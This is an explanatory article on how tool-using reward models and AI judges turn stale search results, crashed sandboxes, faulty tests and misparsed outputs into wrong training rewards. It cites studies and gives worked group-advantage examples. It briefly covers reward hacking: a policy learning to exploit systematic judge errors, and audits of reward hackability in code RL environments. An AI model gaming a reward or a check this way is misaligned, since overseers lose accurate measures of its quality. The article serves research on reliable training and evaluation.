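# How wrong search results and tool outputs become wrong rewards in language-model training

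## What is a tool-using reward model, and where can errors enter its verdict?

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. If a problem has a known solution, a few lines of code can score the answers. Most prompts have no known solution, so developers train a second language model, called the reward model, to score the answers. A tool-using reward model searches the web, runs code or uses a calculator before it scores an answer.

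The policy receives only the reward model's score. A wrong reward therefore trains it in the same way as a right one, and a rising reward is weak evidence of better answers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) used a small reward model, which had reached 84% accuracy on its own benchmark, to train a larger policy to write answers from search results. The paper cautions in a caption that the training curve shows the policy fitting the reward model; an independent judge had to determine whether the answers improved. When the measured reward rises while true quality falls, researchers call this reward hacking.

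### Judges that reason in text

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs of reward model. A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. A generative reward model reasons about the answer in text and then states a verdict, which software converts into a number. A language model that gives verdicts this way is called a judge, whether its developers trained it for the task or only prompted it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a trained judge that reasons over two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks one above the other. The developers then optimised their policy against it.

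Reasoning alone does not give a judge model new facts. Its knowledge is limited to its training data, it can make arithmetic errors, and it can misjudge a program that it reads but does not run. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge can overrate fluent text on a subject it has learned poorly. An earlier prompted judge gave a piece of chess commentary 4.9 points out of 5, although two of the commentary's three main claims were wrong. The paper's own prompted judge splits commentary into single claims and checks each one with chess software. To check the claim that a queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4, it uses a tool to list the squares the queen attacks, finds that b4 is not among them, and rejects the claim.

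Judges without tools also lean towards acceptance. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave several language models long answers to check and counted how many unsupported claims each one passed as supported. With only a prompt and no search, the small model Qwen3-8B passed 89% of them on one benchmark, and the far stronger Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69%. After Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to search and to weigh what it found, it still passed 42%.

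*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two purposes for which developers use tools. Some tools collect evidence the judge could not otherwise see, such as a program's execution log. Others test a particular statement, such as a search engine used to check a date or a theorem prover used to check a step in a proof.

### Themis, the first case

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes Themis, which is built on Vicuna-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and has seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google Search. Themis reaches a score in five steps. The paper illustrates them with an answer to a school problem about fruit, which contains the line 60 − (2 × 12) = 34.

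1. Thought: the model considers whether it needs a tool, and settles on checking the sums.
2. Action: it names the calculator and passes it each equation in the answer.
3. Observation: the calculator returns the text that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34.
4. Rationale: the model writes out what follows, namely that the final total must be wrong too.
5. Reward: an extra layer of the network turns everything so far into one number.

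Li and colleagues write the whole record, or trajectory, as

$$c_{1\ldots T} = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T, s_T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the thought and action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the observation that came back, $T$ is the number of tool calls and $s_T$ is the rationale. The reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ is $r_\theta(x, y, c_{1\ldots T})$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The observations are part of $c_{1\ldots T}$, so a wrong observation is an input to the score just as a correct one is.

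To learn the scoring, Themis saw pairs of answers to the same question, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and minimised the pairwise ranking loss that ordinary reward models use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.05 if the better answer scores three points higher, and 3.05 if it scores three points lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a single score has no absolute meaning. In a second part of the training, Themis learned to write the steps by imitating examples. GPT-4 supplied the thoughts, tool calls and rationales, people ran the tools, and Li and colleagues filtered out malformed runs.

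On 1,469 test questions, Themis gave the better answer the higher score in 93.3% of cases, against 75.6% for the same base model without tools. Li and colleagues report the difference as a 17.7% gain, meaning percentage points. The gain varied widely between tools. On translation questions accuracy rose from 34%, which is below chance, to 91%, and the sizes of the test sets imply that this category supplies about two thirds of the overall gain. Accuracy reached 100% on questions about dates and the weather. Google Search, the only tool that returns open-ended text from strangers, was also the only one that did not help Themis. On search questions it scored 65%, against 72% for the model without tools, a gap of ten questions out of 134. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data, much of it from Reddit, and search did help when they trained a separate model on search questions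 alone.

Li and colleagues then trained policies against both reward models. Across 200 prompts, human raters preferred the policy trained with Themis in all four domains. Later systems, including OpenReward and TIR-Judge (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*), train the judge to use tools through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts. These judges state their verdicts in text.

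### Six stages from answer to reward

Suppose that in July 2026 a policy answers a question about Cabo Verde with "Francisco Carvalho, a former mayor of Praia, is the prime minister." The answer is correct. Carvalho took office on 19 June 2026, replacing Ulisses Correia e Silva, who had been prime minister since 2016, according to Xinhua's *Francisco Carvalho sworn in as Cabo Verde's PM* (2026). Six stages separate this answer from its reward, and an error can enter at each.

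The judge first chooses what to check. The sentence makes two claims, one about the city and one about the country, and a judge that looks up only the first misses the one that matters. EAVer, a trained verifier from Zheng and colleagues, lists the claims in an answer, rates its confidence in each and groups them by subject. It searches only for groups that contain a claim it rated medium or low. This saves many searches, but the model may never look up a claim it is confidently wrong about. A judge whose training data end in 2025 could well be that confident about Correia e Silva.

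Next, the reward model writes the search query, or a test if it is checking a program. Themis once made an error at this step while checking an answer about the fight-or-flight response. It called Google Search with an empty query and received a dictionary entry for the word "none", presumably because some software had turned the empty field into that word.

When the tool then runs, it may crash or return outdated information. Search services keep copies of pages, and *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes a way to detect when they answer from a copy. The tester asks about a page once so that the service stores it, asks again 20 minutes later, and compares the second reply with the current page. A judge that relies on such a service could write a perfect query about Cabo Verde in July and still get the page as it was in June. The paper's trials concern commercial search services and involve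 no reward model.

Software then parses the raw output, cutting and formatting it into the observation that the judge will read. To save space, TIR-Judge keeps only the last line of an error message from the code interpreter. That line usually gives the type of error, but the part of the program that caused it may have been identified in an earlier line, and the judge then has to guess. Parsing a web page can also remove a detail as small as the publication date.

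The fifth stage is reading. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It replied that the statement was accurate, citing an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna was acting as a search assistant and was not part of a training run, but a search-using judge also checks stated facts against the web. A trained reward model can make the same mistake, since Themis's scores largely followed the observation even when Li and colleagues had altered it by hand.

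In the last step, software turns the verdict into a number. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced how a prompted fact-checker handled the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found the right sentence, and the judge's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but the judge entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed this verdict, an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information".

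A training pipeline that gives a reward of 1 for "supported" and 0 for any other verdict would still have rewarded this false claim correctly, because the mistaken verdict also earns 0. But a true claim that the fact-checker fails to mark as supported would wrongly get 0 too. Across 293 claims, the fact-checker returned "not enough information" for 34 that had a definite answer, and in 33 of those the judge had the complete evidence. The judge abstained in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18 it reached a definite verdict, which the fact-checker's rules overturned. Better search would have fixed almost none of these errors. However, in this part of the study Pavlíček and colleagues searched tiny collections that held little besides the relevant evidence, so the figures locate errors that occur after a successful search and don't measure how often search succeeds on the open web.

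### Kinds of error

A tool failure is visible when it produces an error message or a timeout, and silent when the wrong output looks like a normal one. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Wiki Search returned a notice that the call had failed, which no reader could mistake for evidence. The dictionary entry for "none", by contrast, came back as an ordinary search result. Themis still scored that answer in line with human preference, and its output noted that the results offered nothing specific. But a page on the wrong word is easy to dismiss, and a page that gives last year's holder of the right office is much harder to dismiss. The status information returned with a page therefore matters. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports that Anthropic's service gives the time at which it fetched a page and a code for any error, while Google's gives only success or error. A stale copy marked "success" is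 a silent failure unless something else in the text shows its age.

A verdict can be a false acceptance, which rewards a wrong answer, or a false rejection, which scores a correct answer as wrong. Training a judge to avoid one error tends to produce more of the other. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ARBITER that writes and runs its own tests on programs from coding contests. In one comparison, they subtracted an extra half point from its training reward whenever it accepted a faulty program. On 630 hard programs, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that it accepted fell from 77% to 63%. This amounted to 15 fewer false acceptances and 29 more false rejections. They left the penalty out of the final version.

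Random and systematic errors differ in what the policy can learn from them. An error is random if its probability does not depend on what the answer says. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) models its judge along these lines, as a noisy channel that sometimes reports a finished task as unfinished or the reverse. The policy cannot make such an error more likely by changing what it writes, so it has nothing to exploit. A systematic error recurs for a recognisable kind of answer, which the policy can learn to produce.

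Timeouts on an overloaded server look random, but if long programs time out more often than short ones, the error is systematic and training will favour short programs. An outdated page causes a systematic error because it counts against every answer that names the new office-holder for as long as the search engine keeps returning it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of reward sources for coding agents, argues that training widens the gap between what a reward measures and what its designers want.

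### An outdated page in numbers

Many current training methods compare answers to the same prompt with one another. The policy writes a group of $m$ answers, each receives a reward $R_i$, and the group-relative advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_m)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_m)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Hu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues train their judges with this formula, and it works in the same way for a policy that a judge is scoring.

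Suppose it is still July 2026 and the question is who is prime minister of Cabo Verde. The policy writes four answers. Most of its training data predate the change of government, so three answers name Correia e Silva and one names Carvalho. The judge searches, and the top result is a 2025 profile that describes Correia e Silva as prime minister. The judge reads the page accurately and compares each answer with it. The answer naming Carvalho is correct but contradicts the page, so it receives reward 0, while the three outdated answers receive 1.

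| Answer | Reward with a current page | Advantage | Reward with the outdated page | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho (one answer) | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Correia e Silva (three answers) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |

The outdated page has reversed the sign for all four answers. This one silent failure caused a false rejection and three false acceptances, so the update pushes the policy away from the only correct answer. That answer also gets the largest push of the four because it was the only one rejected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a reward computed over a stale store of pages rewards the policy for confidently retrieving an outdated fact, even if the system has logged every step faithfully.

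The result depends on how the pipeline handles the group. If the judge searches separately for each answer and includes the name from the answer in the query, as Luna did with PayPal, the search for Carvalho may well find the news of the inauguration, while the search for Correia e Silva finds the old profile. All four answers then receive 1, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A visible failure can also be harmless. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model trained for scientific work, describes a pipeline that records crashed runs and unreadable verifier outputs separately from failures at the task. With the 2025 profile nothing crashes, so the reward of 0 goes into the update like any other.

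## How do poor or outdated search results become wrong verdicts?

Outdated pages are not the only search results that can mislead a judge. Most of the evidence about such results comes from automatic fact-checkers. Much like a reward model that uses search, they split an answer into claims, search for evidence and label each claim. None of them supplied rewards to a policy in the experiments below. All are prompted judges except OpenFC, which was trained to search.

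### SAFE, step by step

Many later fact-checkers follow the pattern of SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. SAFE is a prompted judge for long answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe its steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each.
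2. It rewrites each fact so that the fact makes sense alone. Nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a Google query for each remaining fact and reads the top three results, five times over by default. It reads only the snippets, the short extracts that Google prints under each link.
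5. It compares the fact with the snippets and labels it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), which reuses SAFE in another experiment, lists the possible labels as supported, unsupported and irrelevant. There is no separate label for when a search finds nothing, so SAFE labels the fact unsupported.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human raters on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two agreed on 72% of them, and SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all facts, plus any that both it and the raters got wrong. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter test, in which three annotators with full internet access checked 786 facts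 from 18 generated biographies. SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84% of the facts, while FActScore, an earlier checker that uses a single Wikipedia page, agreed on 70%.

Zhao and colleagues print two of SAFE's errors, both false rejections. In one, SAFE labelled as unsupported the true statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes his stage work over several paragraphs. The search snippets described him as an actor, comedian and theatre director and listed films and television shows, but did not plainly state that he had acted in plays. Some ended with the note "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the search words.

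### What newer fact-checkers change

BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own prompted checker, reads a Wikipedia page first. It sends a single Google query only if that page does not support a fact. It then reads five results with their titles, after software deletes the "Missing" notes. BAFE's verdicts matched the annotators' on 89% of the facts, and it took a quarter of SAFE's time. Starting from one coherent page seems to have helped more than SAFE's extra queries, which often returned the same snippets.

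In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) restrict the evidence that the judge uses. They had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims with a prompted judge, using Wikipedia and, for subjects that Wikipedia lacks, 133 vetted websites. Their search query contains only the subject's name, so a false claim cannot steer the search towards pages that repeat it, as it can when a judge copies the answer's wording into the query.

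In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide after each result whether to search again, open a page or stop. The model can make up to 30 tool calls and makes nine on average. It reached 75% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Before training, the same model with the same tools reached 58%.

The way OpenFC summarises and filters web pages would matter if its verdicts became rewards. A second language model summarises every page first, so OpenFC cannot use any information that the summary leaves out. The search tool also removes pages that were published after the claim or whose date it cannot establish. This prevents OpenFC from using hindsight but does not exclude outdated pages. Google's results also change over time, as *PASS-FC* (2025) points out, so the same claim may be checked against different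 evidence in a later training run.

### How a search goes wrong

A page about the wrong entity can look relevant because the names match. *SAFE* (2026), a paper about an unrelated verifier with the same name, gives an example in which a model checking its own reasoning on a question about Lake Eden relied on a passage about a hamlet called Eden. The evidence about the lake was in the tenth passage. The same confusion could lead a reward model to reject a correct claim because a namesake has different dates, or to accept a wrong claim because the namesake's dates fit.

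In the tests reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), off-topic pages did the most harm when they replaced the correct source. Kumar and colleagues gave a prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers in which people had already marked the errors. The judge made 7.5 unfounded complaints per error-free answer with the correct source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with the source for a different question. When the correct source was hidden among up to ten irrelevant documents, the judge's detection of real errors fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

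*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a similar test in which the judges should have given no verdict, because each of the 300 claims came only with evidence that belonged to other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a definite verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion reached a definite verdict on 21. The smaller judge's 43 verdicts included 32 refutations. Of the 43, 27 matched the correct label, presumably because the model had retained something about those claims from training, and 16 did not.

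Sometimes the search finds the right subject but too little about it. FActScore checked a statement from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, against Flaherty's Wikipedia page. That page does not mention the director, so FActScore rejected the statement, although the film's own page confirms it. Finding the relevant passage matters more than retrieving a lot of text. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source, and a judge that saw only these kept 98% of its ability to find errors. When they removed only those sentences, the judge's unfounded complaints nearly tripled.

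A page can also be false from the start. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* reports that Google's AI search features treated forums and social posts as equal in authority to medical institutions. Those features are search products, but a judge that reads mixed search results also has to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. A list of trusted websites only partly helps, and *SAFE-MR* (2026) warns against equating a domain's reputation with truth. A judge may also fail to act on a claim's origin. The prompted fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied would not refute a claim traced to a satirical site without a passage that stated the refutation, whereas the human annotators accepted the origin as enough.

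Several pages with the same content can look like independent confirmation. SAFE's other printed error concerns the true statement that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. At least three of SAFE's five searches returned the same snippet, beginning "75 wins & 50 nominations", and the repeats added no information. The figure covers awards of every kind, but SAFE took it to mean 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the statement. If three pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, all three will be wrong once in a thousand cases, but if two of them copied the third, all three will be wrong once in ten. Saeed and Razniewski exclude Wikipedia and its mirrors from their search of other websites, so a copied Wikipedia article cannot count as a second source.

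### Outdated documents and incomplete records

An outdated page concerns the right subject and was once correct, and its date may be missing or wrong, as *SAFE-MR* notes. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether four prompted judges notice that an answer relies on a document that is no longer in force. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher records which RFC replaced which. Every question asked which document specified a topic on a given date. For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues produced one wrong answer and three correct ones:

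- The wrong answer cites a document after its replacement has appeared.
- A correct answer cites the replacement.
- Another cites the old document, but the question asks about a date before the replacement existed.
- A third cites an older document that a newer one has updated without replacing it.

These matched answers show whether a judge objects to documents simply because they are old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B objected to 42 of 48 outdated citations, but also to 43 of 48 citations that were correct on the date in question.

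The judges read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues had removed sentences that announced the replacement, so the judges had to infer it. In some conditions, the judges also received a line from an amendment record, a list of replaced documents and their replacements. With a complete record, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

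| Judge | Both texts, no record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it, although the two texts had not changed. A second random choice of deletions produced the same drop. The wording "no replacement recorded" is true, since it describes only the record, but it did not bring any judge back to its earlier level. The judges did not comment on most of the errors they missed. When Shah and colleagues added a code for reporting a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 documents, and no other judge used it for more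 than three.

With the warning, three judges again caught most of the cases they had stopped catching when given the record, but they also raised false alarms again. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. It objected to none when given the record, and to 8 again when the warning was added. The record was correct about all of these documents, so a judge that weighed both the record and the texts had no reason to change its verdicts on them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

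The comparison rests on 36 different replacements across the two draws, all from one collection of technical standards. An amendment record is not a search result, but search results often contain something similar, such as a fact box that names an office-holder, and a judge may trust it over a newer article further down the list. The test was easier than many real searches in one respect, because the judges always had the newer document. If a search returns only the 2025 profile of Correia e Silva, the judge sees no conflicting information.

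### When nothing found counts as false

Missing information in the amendment record misled judges into accepting outdated answers. A fact-checker such as SAFE can instead reject correct claims when its search finds no evidence, because it gives them the same label as claims that the evidence contradicts.

Claims that lack evidence are far more common than claims that the evidence contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski used three labels, which were supported, refuted and insufficient. When GPT-5 mini wrote claims about subjects with a Wikipedia page, the page supported 68.4% of them, refuted 1.2% and had too little evidence to judge the other 30.5%. With only two labels, nearly a third of the claims would have counted as unsupported, although the page contradicted very few of them. The 1.2% may be too high, because the refuted group shrank from 33 claims to 24 when a person reviewed 99 of the judge's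 verdicts, 33 with each label.

How a score treats the insufficient claims changes it completely. If $n_s$ claims are supported, $n_r$ refuted and $n_u$ insufficient, two natural scores are

$$\text{True} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r + n_u} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r}$$

Saeed and Razniewski's figures give 68% on the first and about 98% on the second, for the same articles.

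Either score would make a poor reward. Suppose one answer contains eight well-documented facts, and another contains the same eight plus four correct details about a small town that no indexed page mentions. The first score gives the short answer 1 and the longer one 8/12, so training pushes the policy to leave out the obscure details. The second score gives both answers 1, but it also gives 1 to a third answer that adds four invented details no page contradicts, so the policy is not penalized for inventing them. The search results are the same for the correct obscure details and the invented ones, so no formula applied to those results can tell them apart.

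Such false rejections are also systematic. *SAFE-MR* lists search coverage and the availability of sources in a claim's language among the things that put some claims at a disadvantage. A policy could learn to avoid poorly covered subjects even when it can write about them accurately. The same bias can affect research on factuality. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute the drop to the model running out of reliable knowledge. But BAFE counts every fact it cannot find as an error, and longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, so part of the drop may come from the search.

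A judge can make the same mistake with a text that is correct but incomplete. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in summaries of news articles. When it had the article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. It flagged 80% when it had no reference text, and 85% when it had only another correct summary of the same article. Two good summaries select different details, and the judge treated details missing from the other summary as errors. But on questions with a single right answer, a reference answer made the judge more accurate.

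A fact's absence from a source is sometimes evidence against it. If a complete list of a year's Academy Award nominees omits someone, that person was not nominated that year. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) gives prompted models the rule that a missing fact counts as a "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", as it would be if the model had only a list for another year or a short biography.

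Training a judge to say "unknown" has proved difficult. OpenFC can answer "not enough information", but that was the correct verdict for only 556 of the 7,483 claims used in its reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC from 66% to 72%, but its macro-F1, which gives all four verdicts equal weight, fell from 46 to 38 because it got worse at some of the rarer verdicts. The advantages on "not enough information" claims were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from them. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the advantages by 1.5 for these claims and by 1.2 for claims with conflicting evidence, and added a small reward for efficient searching. Accuracy rose to 75% and macro-F1 to 52.

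Forcing a judge to abstain can also lower accuracy. The fact-checker built by Pavlíček and colleagues has rules that overturn unsupported verdicts. On AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, partly because they withdrew correct refutations.

### Evidence on both sides

Even a complete and current set of pages can lead to a wrong verdict if the pages disagree. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied 150 AVeriTeC claims labeled in the dataset as having conflicting evidence. The prompted judges did not have to search, because they received the evidence that human annotators had collected. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96,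 although it could have chosen "conflicting".

Xu then tested four newer judges one at a time. They gave a one-sided verdict on 21% (Mistral Small 4), 29% (GPT-5.6 Terra), 30% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 48% (gpt-oss-120b) of the conflicting claims. The instructions had strongly encouraged them to answer "conflicting", with three worked examples. When Xu used instructions that only named the four possible labels, the rates rose to 59–64%.

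The judges often gave a one-sided verdict even when they had identified evidence against it. In a further test, Xu told them to list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a one-sided verdict on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of these its own list contained evidence against that verdict. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. The share was lower for the two open-weight judges, at 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. Lists that contained evidence against the verdict typically had two such items.

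A confidence threshold would not catch many of these verdicts, because the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it rightly did. Majority voting hid a warning in 13 of 27 one-sided panel verdicts, where one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. More searching would not help either, since the judges could already see both sides.

The effect on a reward depends on which side the judge takes. If only "supported" earns a reward, a wrong "refuted" doesn't change the reward, since "conflicting" wouldn't earn one either, while a wrong "supported" earns a reward it shouldn't. Xu's rates depend on the dataset's labels. Xu planned an independent human check of the "conflicting" label but did not complete it, so some one-sided verdicts may be defensible.

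### Judges without the source do worse

A developer could avoid search failures by using a judge that relies on its own knowledge, but such judges did only slightly better than guessing in a test by Kumar and colleagues. The test used 1,100 claims from eleven datasets, and each claim had a human label for whether a source document supports it. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

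The choice of judge mattered far less than whether the judge could read the document. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, yet without the document the three judges differed by only about 0.02, and the worst judge with the document easily beat the best without it. Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. One assistant told a user that the retrieved passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answer sounded careful, and a judge that saw only the answer passed it all three times. When the judge could read the passages, it found a price range in the first one and flagged the answer.

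Giving the judge the right document mainly reduced false rejections. The share of supported claims that it wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that its detection of unsupported claims rose less, from a little under 60% to a little over 70%. With the document, the judge still accepted more than a quarter of the unsupported claims.

Prompted judges have similar trouble with the work of research agents. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gave judges an agent's original work and a copy with one planted error, and counted a success only if the judge scored the original higher. The best judge succeeded in 54.5% of cases with a planted tool-use error and 47.5% of cases with an error in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so rates near 50% do not mean that the judge was guessing.

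Kumar and colleagues also had language models revise their answers using a judge's feedback, without changing the models' weights. On factual questions, feedback from a judge that saw the question but no source made the answers worse. On an instruction-following test, the model initially met 84% of the requirements. It met 70% after feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions, and 87% when it was told to revise without feedback.

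## What happens to the reward when code crashes or an output is misread?

Running a program can settle questions that a web page leaves open, but a run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the answer. Suppose a policy writes a function that sorts dates, and a judge tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. If the test fails, the function may be wrong, but the test may also be wrong, perhaps because it expects the day before the month. The sandbox may have run out of memory, lacked a library or hit its time limit. Or the test may be flaky, meaning that it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. A pipeline that records only whether the test passed gives a reward of 0 in all these cases, although that reward is correct only when the function is faulty.

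Researchers have measured these failures mainly in rule-based checkers, such as test suites for coding agents and programs that compare mathematical answers. There is less evidence on prompted judges and very little on trained reward models.

### Faulty tests and failing sandboxes

A judge that writes its own tests can get them wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the developers' fix, called the reference patch, which should pass any fair test. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. The faults included a wrong import path and an assertion that required the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. These tests had to catch particular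 wrong patches, so a judge's ordinary tests may be wrong less often.

Another prompted model then judged whether each test would catch its target. Rajan could check 61 of the model's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong.

Tests written by people also reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from *SWE-Gym*, a set of coding tasks for training agents. Two language models flagged every test condition that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged condition, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in that detail. In 1,091 tasks (48%), the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models judged correct, and both models agreed on 963 of these tasks. The share of correct patches rejected in training could be much lower than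 this share of tasks, because a policy may rarely choose the alternative fix.

The sandbox can fail even if the program and the test are both right. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers first blamed the learning algorithm for slow progress and crashes in training. When they examined a sample of early attempts, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Nearly full disks slowed the machines so much that timeouts invalidated 6–7% of attempts. A bug also replaced some system settings, so verifiers read the wrong values and returned the wrong reward on another 6–7% of samples. Repairs brought the overall error rate below 2%.

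Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, report a more controlled test from Amazon's training system. They ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified reference patches under different execution conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them, including 11 where it changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The code was the same each time, so only the environment can explain the difference.

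Some of these failures are silent. An earlier version of Amazon's software could report a failed command as successful if the message with its exit status arrived in two pieces. The records do not show how often this happened. Rajan found a similar fault in a script that applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A command can also finish normally without running the intended tests. For this reason, KAT-Coder's developers accept a new environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gives the same results on repeated runs.

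### Five ways to handle a failed call

A small example shows what is at stake. A policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and four are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the group-relative advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. Now the sandbox times out on one of the correct answers. If the pipeline gives it 0, the mean falls to 3/8 and the standard deviation to 0.484, and the advantage of the timed-out answer becomes

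$$\frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

Training now makes this correct answer less likely. It also penalizes the four wrong answers slightly less, as their advantage moves from −1 to −0.77, and reinforces the three remaining correct ones more.

| What the pipeline does | Timed-out correct answer | Other three correct answers | Four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
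| Scores it 0.5, as a tie | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
| Retries, and the retry works | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Drops it from the group | no update | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| Lets the judge guess, and the guess is right | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Lets the judge guess, and the guess is wrong | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

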